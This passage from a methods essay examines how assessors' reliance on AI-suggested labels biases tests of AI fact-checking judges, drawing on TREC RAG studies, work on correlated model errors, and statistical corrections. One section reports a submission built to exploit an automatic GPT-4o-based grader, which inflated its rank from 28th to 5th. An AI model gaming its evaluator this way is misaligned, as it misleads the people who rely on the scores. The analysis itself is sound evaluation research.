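| GPT-4o chose "no support" | 18.0% | 19.0% |
| Assessors' "no support" labels that GPT-4o matched (calculated) | 40% | 52% |

The last row shows GPT-4o's recall on unsupported sentences, taking the assessors' labels as correct. A developer would conclude that GPT-4o finds 40% of these sentences if they used one set of labels and 52% if they used the other.

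The topics differed between the two conditions, so the 16-point rise in agreement can't be attributed to copying alone. If the topics had been equally hard and copying explained the whole rise, the formula above would imply that assessors copied about 37% of the labels. But most disagreements involved partial support, which GPT-4o chose for 36% of the sentences in the first set and 32% in the second, so the edited topics may have been slightly easier. Some of the rise may also come from assessors noticing support they would have missed alone.

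The assessors changed 28% of GPT-4o's labels. They also kept rejecting its worst mistakes, with GPT-4o choosing "full support" where the assessor chose "no support" in 5.9% of cases when assessors labeled from scratch and 6.3% when they edited its labels. The suggestions seem to have mattered mainly in borderline cases, where a rater has the least reason to overrule them.

A project that compares only system rankings could miss this effect. GPT-4o ranked the 45 submissions much as the assessors did in both conditions, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.79.

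A companion study, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern for relevance, meaning whether a passage helps to answer a question. It compared the rankings of 77 submissions based on the assessors' grades with those based on grades from UMBRELA, a tool that asks GPT-4o to grade passages from 0 to 3.

| How assessors worked | Topics | Kendall's tau, overall ranking | Kendall's tau, average per topic |
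|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| UMBRELA removed passages it graded 0 | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| UMBRELA removed those passages and showed its other grades | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Upadhyay and colleagues looked mainly at the overall rankings and concluded that having people work alongside the AI had no obvious benefit. The per-topic column suggests that it may also have biased assessors toward UMBRELA's grades. Assessors who saw those grades ranked systems more like UMBRELA did on individual topics, although the topics again differed between conditions.

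The assessors in the middle row never saw an AI grade, but they couldn't correct the error when UMBRELA wrongly filtered out a passage. A fact-checking project that shows raters only the claims an AI has flagged has the same weakness.

### Who was right when GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed?

Thakur and colleagues also asked another person to label 537 sentence–passage pairs from scratch. They drew up to 15 pairs per topic from those on which GPT-4o and the first assessor had disagreed. Llama 3.1 labelled the same pairs.

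| Agreement on the disputed pairs | Topics labelled from scratch | Topics with edited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent person and GPT-4o | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| Independent person and first assessor | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 and first assessor | kappa −0.20 | kappa −0.06 |

One reading is that GPT-4o was often the better labeller, so editing its labels made the final labels more accurate. On the edited topics, the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label and rejected it, yet the independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with them. Thakur and colleagues also found plain mistakes by the assessors. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported, probably after reading too quickly.

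The other reading is that the independent person was more lenient than the assessors, as GPT-4o was. The independent person chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the assessors had chosen "no support" for 47%. GPT-4o and Llama each chose "partial support" for about half. Labellers with different thresholds would produce numbers like these without any of them making a mistake, and one person's labels can't show which threshold is right.

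I think the data support a modest version of the first reading. The assessors' labels contained real mistakes. But the re-check can't show that edited labels are safe for testing GPT-4o, because it covered only disagreements. When an assessor copies a wrong label from GPT-4o, the two agree, so the independent person never sees the mistake. About 3,000 of the edited labels matched GPT-4o's, and nobody re-judged them.

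### Should people review the AI's proposals or write their own?

Dietz and colleagues call over-reliance on an AI's labels the "rubber-stamp effect" and argue that it gets worse as assessors tire.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that a person who corrects a label proposed by an AI never forms an independent opinion, and that mistakes accumulate when a developer then uses those labels to adjust the judge. It also argues against having people score long answers without any help, because they get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go.

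Her alternative is to let people decide what matters and use the AI only to find it in the answers. She calls each piece of information a "nugget". In her prototype:

1. An expert reads anonymised answers in random order and highlights text or types a note.
2. The expert marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. An LLM rewrites the note in a standard form, which the expert can edit.
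4. The software shows which answers match the point, with quotations, so the expert can reword a point that is too broad or too narrow.
5. The LLM checks every answer against the finished list, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking.

In her example, an expert notes that the popularity of avocados has increased crime in Mexico. The LLM turns the note into a question about how global demand for avocados has contributed to crime there, but it cannot add a point of its own.

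Dietz describes a prototype but reports no user experiment, so nobody has yet shown that its lists are less biased than edited AI labels. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) provides some evidence on the matching step. It tested an AI judge that matched systems' output to rubrics for assessing the trustworthiness of news. The judge agreed with TREC assessors on 86.7% of answer-level labels, but kappa was only 0.50. Those figures imply that chance alone would produce about 73% agreement, so the matching still needs checking.

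The design also leaves some AI influence, because the expert reads AI answers before writing any points. If several answers wrongly say that Marie Curie won the 1911 prize in Physics, an expert who misses the error could highlight the claim as essential. A project could reduce this risk by requiring a source for every point. Like the medical rubrics, the list has to be combined with claim-by-claim checking.

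Dietz and colleagues add that a secret list protects a test only if an LLM can't guess what is on it. They suggest having an LLM write its own list and checking whether using that list changes the ranking of systems. If the ranking hardly changes, the human list adds little protection.

AI help can influence reference answers too. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST assessors had access to answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Phi-4 while writing test questions. NIST later supplied reference answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded other models' answers against these references. If the AI answers shaped the references, GPT-5 was partly grading other models against answers from its own model family.

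### Systems that contain their own judge

An AI judge can look reliable even when it is tested against labels made without AI, if few of the systems in the test use a similar judge internally. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, argue that UMBRELA's close match with people at TREC depended on this condition.

The WaterlooClarke team built a submission to exploit the automatic grading. The team pooled passages from 15 of its preliminary search runs, then had GPT-4o grade them and choose between the best ones. UMBRELA ranked the submission 5th, while the human assessors ranked it 28th.

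Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system did something similar. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and compared the rankings again. Human assessors scored the reordered results higher, so the technique does improve search, but UMBRELA became a worse measure of search quality.

| Agreement between UMBRELA and people | Original systems | Systems reordered with UMBRELA |
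|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems ranked in opposite order, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau, top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The drop is smaller among the top 20 than among the top 60, because UMBRELA's grades and the assessors' already differed on which systems were best. Only 27 topics were labelled by hand, so some of that disagreement may be noise.

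The unaided human labels revealed the inflated scores. If assessors had edited UMBRELA's grades instead, their labels would have moved towards UMBRELA's and hidden part of the gap. The equivalent case for a factual judge is a chatbot that uses the same checker to revise its answers before anyone sees them. The remaining errors would be mostly ones the checker can't detect, so a project should include such revised answers when it tests the judge.

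### Do different models make different mistakes?

One way to avoid circularity is to help raters with one developer's model and test another developer's model as the judge. This works only if the two models make different mistakes.

Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests and found that they were systematically correlated across models, though each model also had odd patterns of its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. On four-option questions, models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models, unsurprisingly, matched 97% of the time. But a Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers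 knew of no publicly stated link between them.

That pair is an extreme case. In general, the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, as were those of models with shared characteristics. If this still holds, choosing a different developer will protect less against shared errors as models improve.

These figures don't translate directly to fact-checking. When the only labels are "true" and "false", two models that are both wrong about a claim always give it the same label, so the important figure is how often their errors fall on the same claims. Suppose the helper and the judge are each wrong on 20 of 100 claims, including 12 that both get wrong. They then agree on 84 claims, because both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 12.

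| Whose labels the rater copies on half of the claims | Judge's agreement with the rater's labels |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 68% |
| A helper whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's | 68% |
| A helper that shares 12 of the judge's 20 mistakes | 76% |
| The judge itself | 84% |

In this example, switching to another developer's model removes half of the inflation. The TREC results suggest that the overlap between different developers' models can be large, since Llama 3.1 sided with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did. Some of that agreement came from a shared preference for "partial support" rather than shared factual mistakes, but it would bias the labels in the same way.

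### Ranking the remedies

The remedies below run from the one that blocks the most AI influence to the one that blocks the least.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An unaided control sample | All copying, within the sample | Copying in the other labels |
| 2. Label first, see help later | Copying in the first label | Copying in the final label |
| 3. Evidence only | Copying of the AI's verdict and reasoning | A one-sided choice of evidence |
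| 4. A helper from a different developer | Copying of mistakes that only the tested judge makes | Mistakes that models share |
| 5. Planted wrong suggestions | Nothing directly, but they measure copying and may discourage it | Copying of more convincing mistakes |

**An unaided control sample**, which the TREC studies lacked, should be a random part of the same material. Raters label it without any AI help, including AI summaries in search results. If copying raises a judge's agreement with raters from 68% to 84%, about 110 claims in each group are usually enough to detect the increase. Detecting a five-point increase takes about 1,300 per group. If the two groups give different results, the project should report the judge's score on the control sample.

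Raters can **label first and see the AI's help later**, then revise their labels. This takes a second pass, but the first labels can be used to test the AI that gave the help, and the final labels can be used to count errors. Raters may take less care with the first label if they know help is coming. A control group that never gets help would show whether they do.

**Evidence only** shows raters retrieved passages without the AI's opinion, which reduced over-reliance in the experiments on what to show them. But if the passages come from the search system that the judge under test uses, the rater and the judge may miss the same page and make the same mistake. Raters should be able to run their own searches, or the passages should come from a different search system.

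**A helper from a different developer** is inexpensive and worth adding to the first three remedies. A project can estimate how much it helps by running the helper and the judge on claims with trusted labels and counting the claims that both get wrong. For automatic grading, Dietz and colleagues suggest a stricter version in which several models vote, none of them related to the system under test. They concede that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

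**Planted wrong suggestions** are another proposal from Dietz and colleagues. The project reverses some of the AI's labels and rewards raters who notice. If unaided raters give the planted wrong label on a share $w_u$ of these claims and assisted raters give it on a share $w_a$, the share of labels that raters copy is roughly

$$c = \frac{w_a - w_u}{1 - w_u}$$

Suppose 50 claims carry a planted wrong suggestion. Unaided raters choose the wrong label on 10 of them, and assisted raters on 30. The estimated copying rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or half. Real AI mistakes often come with plausible reasons, so a test that only reverses the label will probably underestimate copying. The project has to remove the planted claims before it uses the labels.

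TREC moved towards separate labelling in its 2025 track. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes assessors and the model GPT-OSS 120B each labelling support, without the previous year's editing condition. Assessors still edited AI drafts of the points that a good answer should contain.

Raters working without AI help still miss errors, so some of their labels need adjudication. Adjudicating only the claims on which the judge and the raters disagree would favour the judge, much as GPT-5 benefited in the medical study from a pool of errors it had helped to build. Adjudicators should therefore also review a random sample of claims on which the judge and the raters agreed. They should not know who gave which label or see the judge's reasoning.

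## Testing an AI judge against assisted labels

The reference labels can determine which AI judge looks better. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers contain a factual error, and unaided raters notice 80 of them. Judge A flags exactly those 80 answers. Judge B flags 160 of the 200, including the same 80, and no correct answers.

| Reference labels | Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided raters (80 errors) | Precision | 100% | 50% |
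| | Recall | 100% | 100% |
| | Accuracy | 100% | 92% |
| Corrected (200 errors) | Precision | 100% | 100% |
| | Recall | 40% | 80% |
| | Accuracy | 88% | 96% |

Half of judge B's flags are real errors that the unaided raters missed. These flags look like false alarms when compared with the unaided labels, so a developer who trusted those labels would choose judge A.

Helping the raters may only shift the problem to a different judge. If they saw judge B's flags and accepted them all, the labels would mark 160 errors. Judge B would then get a perfect score, and a third judge that caught all 200 errors would appear to raise 40 false alarms.

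### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A judge and a yes-or-no label disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the judge is wrong on a share $e_J$ of the answers, the labels are wrong on a share $e_L$, and both are wrong on a share $b$, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - e_J - e_L + 2b$$

Random slips by raters are unrelated to the judge's mistakes, so $b$ is $e_J \times e_L$. If such slips make 10% of the labels wrong, judge A, which is right on 88% of answers, matches 80.4% of the labels, and judge B, which is right on 96%, matches 86.8%. Both scores fall and the gap between them narrows, so detecting the gap takes more answers, but judge B still scores higher.

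In the opening example, however, judge A is wrong on the same 12% of answers as the labels, so its agreement with them is 1 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.24, or 100%. Judge B shares only a third of the raters' mistakes, so its agreement is 92%. Shared mistakes can therefore make a less accurate judge score higher than a more accurate one.

Random mistakes can also reverse the judges' ranking on accuracy if raters miss more than half of the errors. Suppose the raters again catch 80 of the 200 errors, but this time a random 80. Judge A flagged about 32 of these and judge B about 64, so their measured recall is 40% and 80%, which matches their true recall. But judge A's measured accuracy is 90.4% and judge B's is 88.8%, because most of the real errors that each judge flags are now labeled "no error". Recall is the safer measure here, although it didn't help in the opening example, where both judges had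 100% recall against the unaided labels.

Assisted labels contain random mistakes when raters click the wrong button, misread a passage or get tired, and a second rater can catch many of these. The labels can also share mistakes with the judge, because raters may copy its verdict, read only the passages its search system found, or check a list of claims in which a similar model has silently corrected an error. Adding raters who get the same help doesn't remove these shared mistakes.

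Unaided raters can also make the same mistakes as a judge. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, confident wording led crowdworkers to miss errors, and it may also sway a judge trained on such ratings.

Once a project has corrected labels, it can look for shared mistakes by calculating each judge's recall separately on the errors the raters caught and the errors they missed. If the raters' misses were random, the two figures would be about equal. Judge A caught all the errors the raters caught and none of the 120 they missed. Judge B also caught all the errors the raters caught, along with 80 of the 120 they missed (67%). A gap can also arise because some errors are hard for everyone, so it doesn't prove that raters copied the judge.

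### A procedure for testing judges

1. Draw a random sample of answers, rather than only those on which the judge and the raters disagree.
2. Have one group of raters label a random part of the sample without AI help, and another group label the same part with help.
3. Have experts adjudicate the flagged answers and a random selection of the unflagged ones, without seeing the judge's output.
4. Calculate each judge's recall for each type of error, and its false alarm rate on correct answers.
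5. Calculate a confidence interval for every figure.
6. Rank the judges under the unaided, assisted and adjudicated labels, and compare the rankings.

In step 2, both groups have to label the same answers. Thakur and colleagues used different topics for the unaided and edited labels, so they couldn't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the topics.

Step 3 includes unflagged answers because raters and judges together still miss some errors. Suppose they flag 200 of 1,000 answers, and adjudicators confirm 176 errors. The adjudicators also check 100 of the 800 unflagged answers and find three errors. Each checked answer represents eight unflagged ones, so the three errors become 24, for an estimated total of 200. A judge that caught 160 errors has a recall of 80%. If the adjudicators had skipped the unflagged answers, its recall would have seemed to be 91% (160 of 176).

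Confidence intervals for recall depend on the number of errors in the sample rather than the number of answers. A judge that catches 160 of 200 errors has 80% recall, with a 95% interval of 74% to 85%. A judge that catches 32 of 40 errors of one type, such as wrong dates, also has 80% recall for that type, but the interval is 65% to 90%. If 5% of answers contain errors, a project needs about 4,000 answers to find 200 errors.

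In *Beyond Majority Vote*, GPT-5 caught five of the six errors that all the first annotators had reported. That is a recall of 83%, but the interval is 43% to 100%, so the result is very weak evidence of how many errors GPT-5 catches.

The same study calculated its intervals by bootstrapping: drawing thousands of new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. For the scores, the researchers drew whole answers rather than sections, because real evaluations also draw whole answers. Drawing single sections made the intervals too narrow by up to three percentage points of recall at either end. The same resamples can be used to rank judges. If judge B beats judge A in 70% of them, the order is still uncertain, but 99% would be strong evidence that B is better.

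A ranking that stays the same across label sets is reassuring only if the sets have different weaknesses. If the same AI flagged errors for all three sets, all three may favour that AI.

### Correcting many weak labels with a few trusted ones

Because adjudicating every answer is expensive, a project can adjudicate a small random sample and use it to correct a score calculated on a much larger set of weaker labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) cites one such method, prediction-powered inference, among ways to correct labels made by a model. The same arithmetic works for labels made by assisted raters.

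Suppose assisted raters have labelled $N$ answers, and experts have also labelled a random $n$ of them. For each answer $i$, let $g_i$ be 1 if the judge matches the assisted label and 0 if it doesn't. Let $t_i$ be the same for the expert label. The judge's corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (t_i - g_i)$$

The first term is the judge's score on the weak labels. The second is the average error in that score, measured on the sample.

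For example, a judge matches 90% of 10,000 assisted labels. Experts label a random 500 of the same answers, with these results.

| Judge matches the assisted label | Judge matches the expert label | Answers | $t_i - g_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 420 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 30 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 5 | +1 |
| No | No | 45 | 0 |

The correction is (5 − 30) / 500, or −5 percentage points, so the judge's accuracy is about 85%. The standard error is

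$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t-g)}{n}}$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 85% ± 2.4 points. The 500 expert labels alone would have given ± 3.1 points. The 10,000 weak labels therefore added as much precision as nearly 400 more expert labels.

This example also shows why the sample has to be random. If the experts had reviewed only the 50 answers on which the judge and the assisted raters disagreed, they would have found the five mislabeled answers in the third row but not the 30 in the second. The corrected accuracy would have risen to 91% instead of falling to 85%.

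If the weak labels are very poor, the corrected score can be less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. For example, computing judge B's score from 10,000 of the unaided labels in the opening example and correcting it with 500 expert labels would give an interval of ± 3.1 points, compared with ± 1.7 points for the expert labels alone. A refinement multiplies each $g_i$ by a weight between 0 and 1, which is smaller when the weak labels match the expert labels poorly. A weight of 0 ignores the weak labels.

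Recall is a ratio, so it needs two corrected figures. The project estimates the share of all answers that contain an error and the share that contain an error the judge flagged, corrects each with the formula above, and divides the second by the first. The method can't fix mistakes in the trusted labels, so any error that the experts also miss still affects the result.

### Could the judge replace a rater?

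Instead of measuring the judge's accuracy, a project can test whether the judge agrees with human raters as well as they agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three raters and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and that rater agree with the remaining raters.
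3. Calculate $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper.
5. Repeat for each rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
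6. Accept the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change the result. Suppose the rater does better than the judge on 12 of 100 claims, the judge does better on eight, and they tie on 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. The judge easily passes the test against this rater with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 (t = −3.6) but fails with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 (t = −1.3).

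On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed with some style of prompt. The datasets were mostly about opinion or classification, and the LLMs date from 2024. The task closest to fact-checking was rating summaries on four qualities, including consistency with the source text. Most of the LLMs passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

When factual errors are rare, the basic version of the test can pass a judge that catches none of them. Suppose three experts agree on every one of 100 answers and mark eight as containing an error. A judge that approves everything matches them on the other 92, so it does worse than each expert on only eight answers and passes with $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 (t = −4.4). Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a project that counts rare errors should use it or report recall alongside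 the result.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the original test, designed a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three labels with the LLM's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if the lower end of the resulting range shows that alpha has fallen by no more than

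$$0.1 \times (1 - \alpha_{\text{people}})$$

If the people's own alpha is 0.6, for example, the LLM may lower it by up to 0.04.

Because alpha corrects for chance, the new test rejects the judge that approves everything. In the example with three experts, replacing one with that judge lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.47. But the test would also reject judge B. If three raters all noticed the same 80 errors in the opening example, replacing one with judge A would leave alpha at 1, while replacing one with judge B would lower it to 0.72. Judge B finds twice as many errors as judge A, but it fails the test because the raters missed the additional errors.

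Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the people. When they simulated such a bias, the test still rarely accepted an LLM that made more random mistakes than the people did. However, the test could still reject a good judge.

The test worked well on a set of small photographs, the only real dataset in the paper with a reported comparison to independently known answers. It passed eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. People were right 94% of the time on those photographs, so their labels were a good standard, but labels from raters who miss most errors in long answers are not.

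Omar and colleagues often needed only about 100 items for the test, although yes-or-no labels require more. They advise against using it when the human annotators' alpha is below 0.2. The first-pass annotators in *Beyond Majority Vote* had an alpha of 0.15 on sections of medical answers, so passing the test against their labels would have meant little.

### Does the choice of reference change the ranking?

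Several studies have scored the same checkers against two or more sets of human labels. Label corrections by Nahum and colleagues moved a small model from second place to eighth, and those by Seo and colleagues moved MiniCheck from second to fifth. In both studies, AI models chose which labels people should re-examine. These are the closest real equivalents of the two-judge example, although the starting labels came from published datasets rather than preference ratings.

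In *Beyond Majority Vote*, adjudication raised the measured precision of GPT-5's warnings from 2% to 90%. The researchers then ran GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash nine more times each with the same prompt and scored them against two references, one adjudicated by medical experts and the other by fact-checkers.

| Median of nine runs | Precision, medical experts | Recall, medical experts | Precision, fact-checkers | Recall, fact-checkers |
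|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

GPT-5 caught more errors than Gemini under both references, and the two models' precision was nearly equal. This ranking may not be reliable, because GPT-5 had helped to select the sections for both groups of adjudicators. An error that only Gemini found would count as a false alarm under both references. The researchers suggest that GPT-5's higher recall may come from the similarity between its runs. The comparison would have been fairer if the adjudicators had also reviewed Gemini's warnings.

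*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* also found that GPT-4 scored much higher against assisted labels than against unaided ones. But the study's themes were subjective, so there were no factual answers to show which score was right.

Feng and colleagues scored 13 LLM judges without any human labels. For each of 650 questions, they gave each judge every pair of six answers twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. They counted how often a judge's choice changed with the order and how many of its choices contradicted one another, as when a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

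The more consistent judges also made fewer errors on two existing benchmarks with reference labels. The rank correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing, and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. A full run of the consistency tests costs under $7 with an inexpensive model, so a project can use them to screen out unreliable judges before it pays for labels. But consistency doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

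Feng and colleagues also applied their measure to 20 graduate students, using 50 questions. Reversing the order of two similar answers changed the choice for 33% of pairs among the students and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent model. This comparison puts the students at a disadvantage, because a different student judged each order, while the same model judged both. Still, the result shows that labels from a single person are a noisy reference even when the rater is careful, since the students spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each of these pairs.

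None of these studies scored the same judges against both plain preference ratings and labels from raters who checked the same answers against evidence. That experiment would show directly how often a developer who relies on preferences chooses the wrong judge for finding factual errors.

### When to keep preference labels

Preference labels are still the right reference when the question is which answer people find more useful. If two travel plans are both accurate but one is easier to follow, their error labels are identical, so a judge could choose between them at random without lowering its score against those labels. As Omar and colleagues point out, no outside fact can settle such a question of quality, so human judgment defines the correct label.

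Even then, the raters need to agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' tests, inter-rater agreement (alpha) was 0.28 for people who compared text answers and close to zero for people who compared generated videos or speech. When raters barely agree, passing as a substitute for them doesn't show that an LLM can recognise a better answer.

Preferences also differ between groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed the test against all the raters together, but only one passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed with Latinx raters. To learn what users prefer, a project should therefore recruit raters who resemble them and report the results by group where it has enough labels.

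Preference raters can still reward a false statement because it makes an answer look more complete. A project can reduce this problem by checking the facts first and collecting preferences only between answers in which the checkers found no errors. It can then test the judge's factual verdicts against the checkers' labels, and the judge's choices between those answers against the raters' preferences. Combining the two scores would let a judge offset missed factual errors by matching the raters' preferences.
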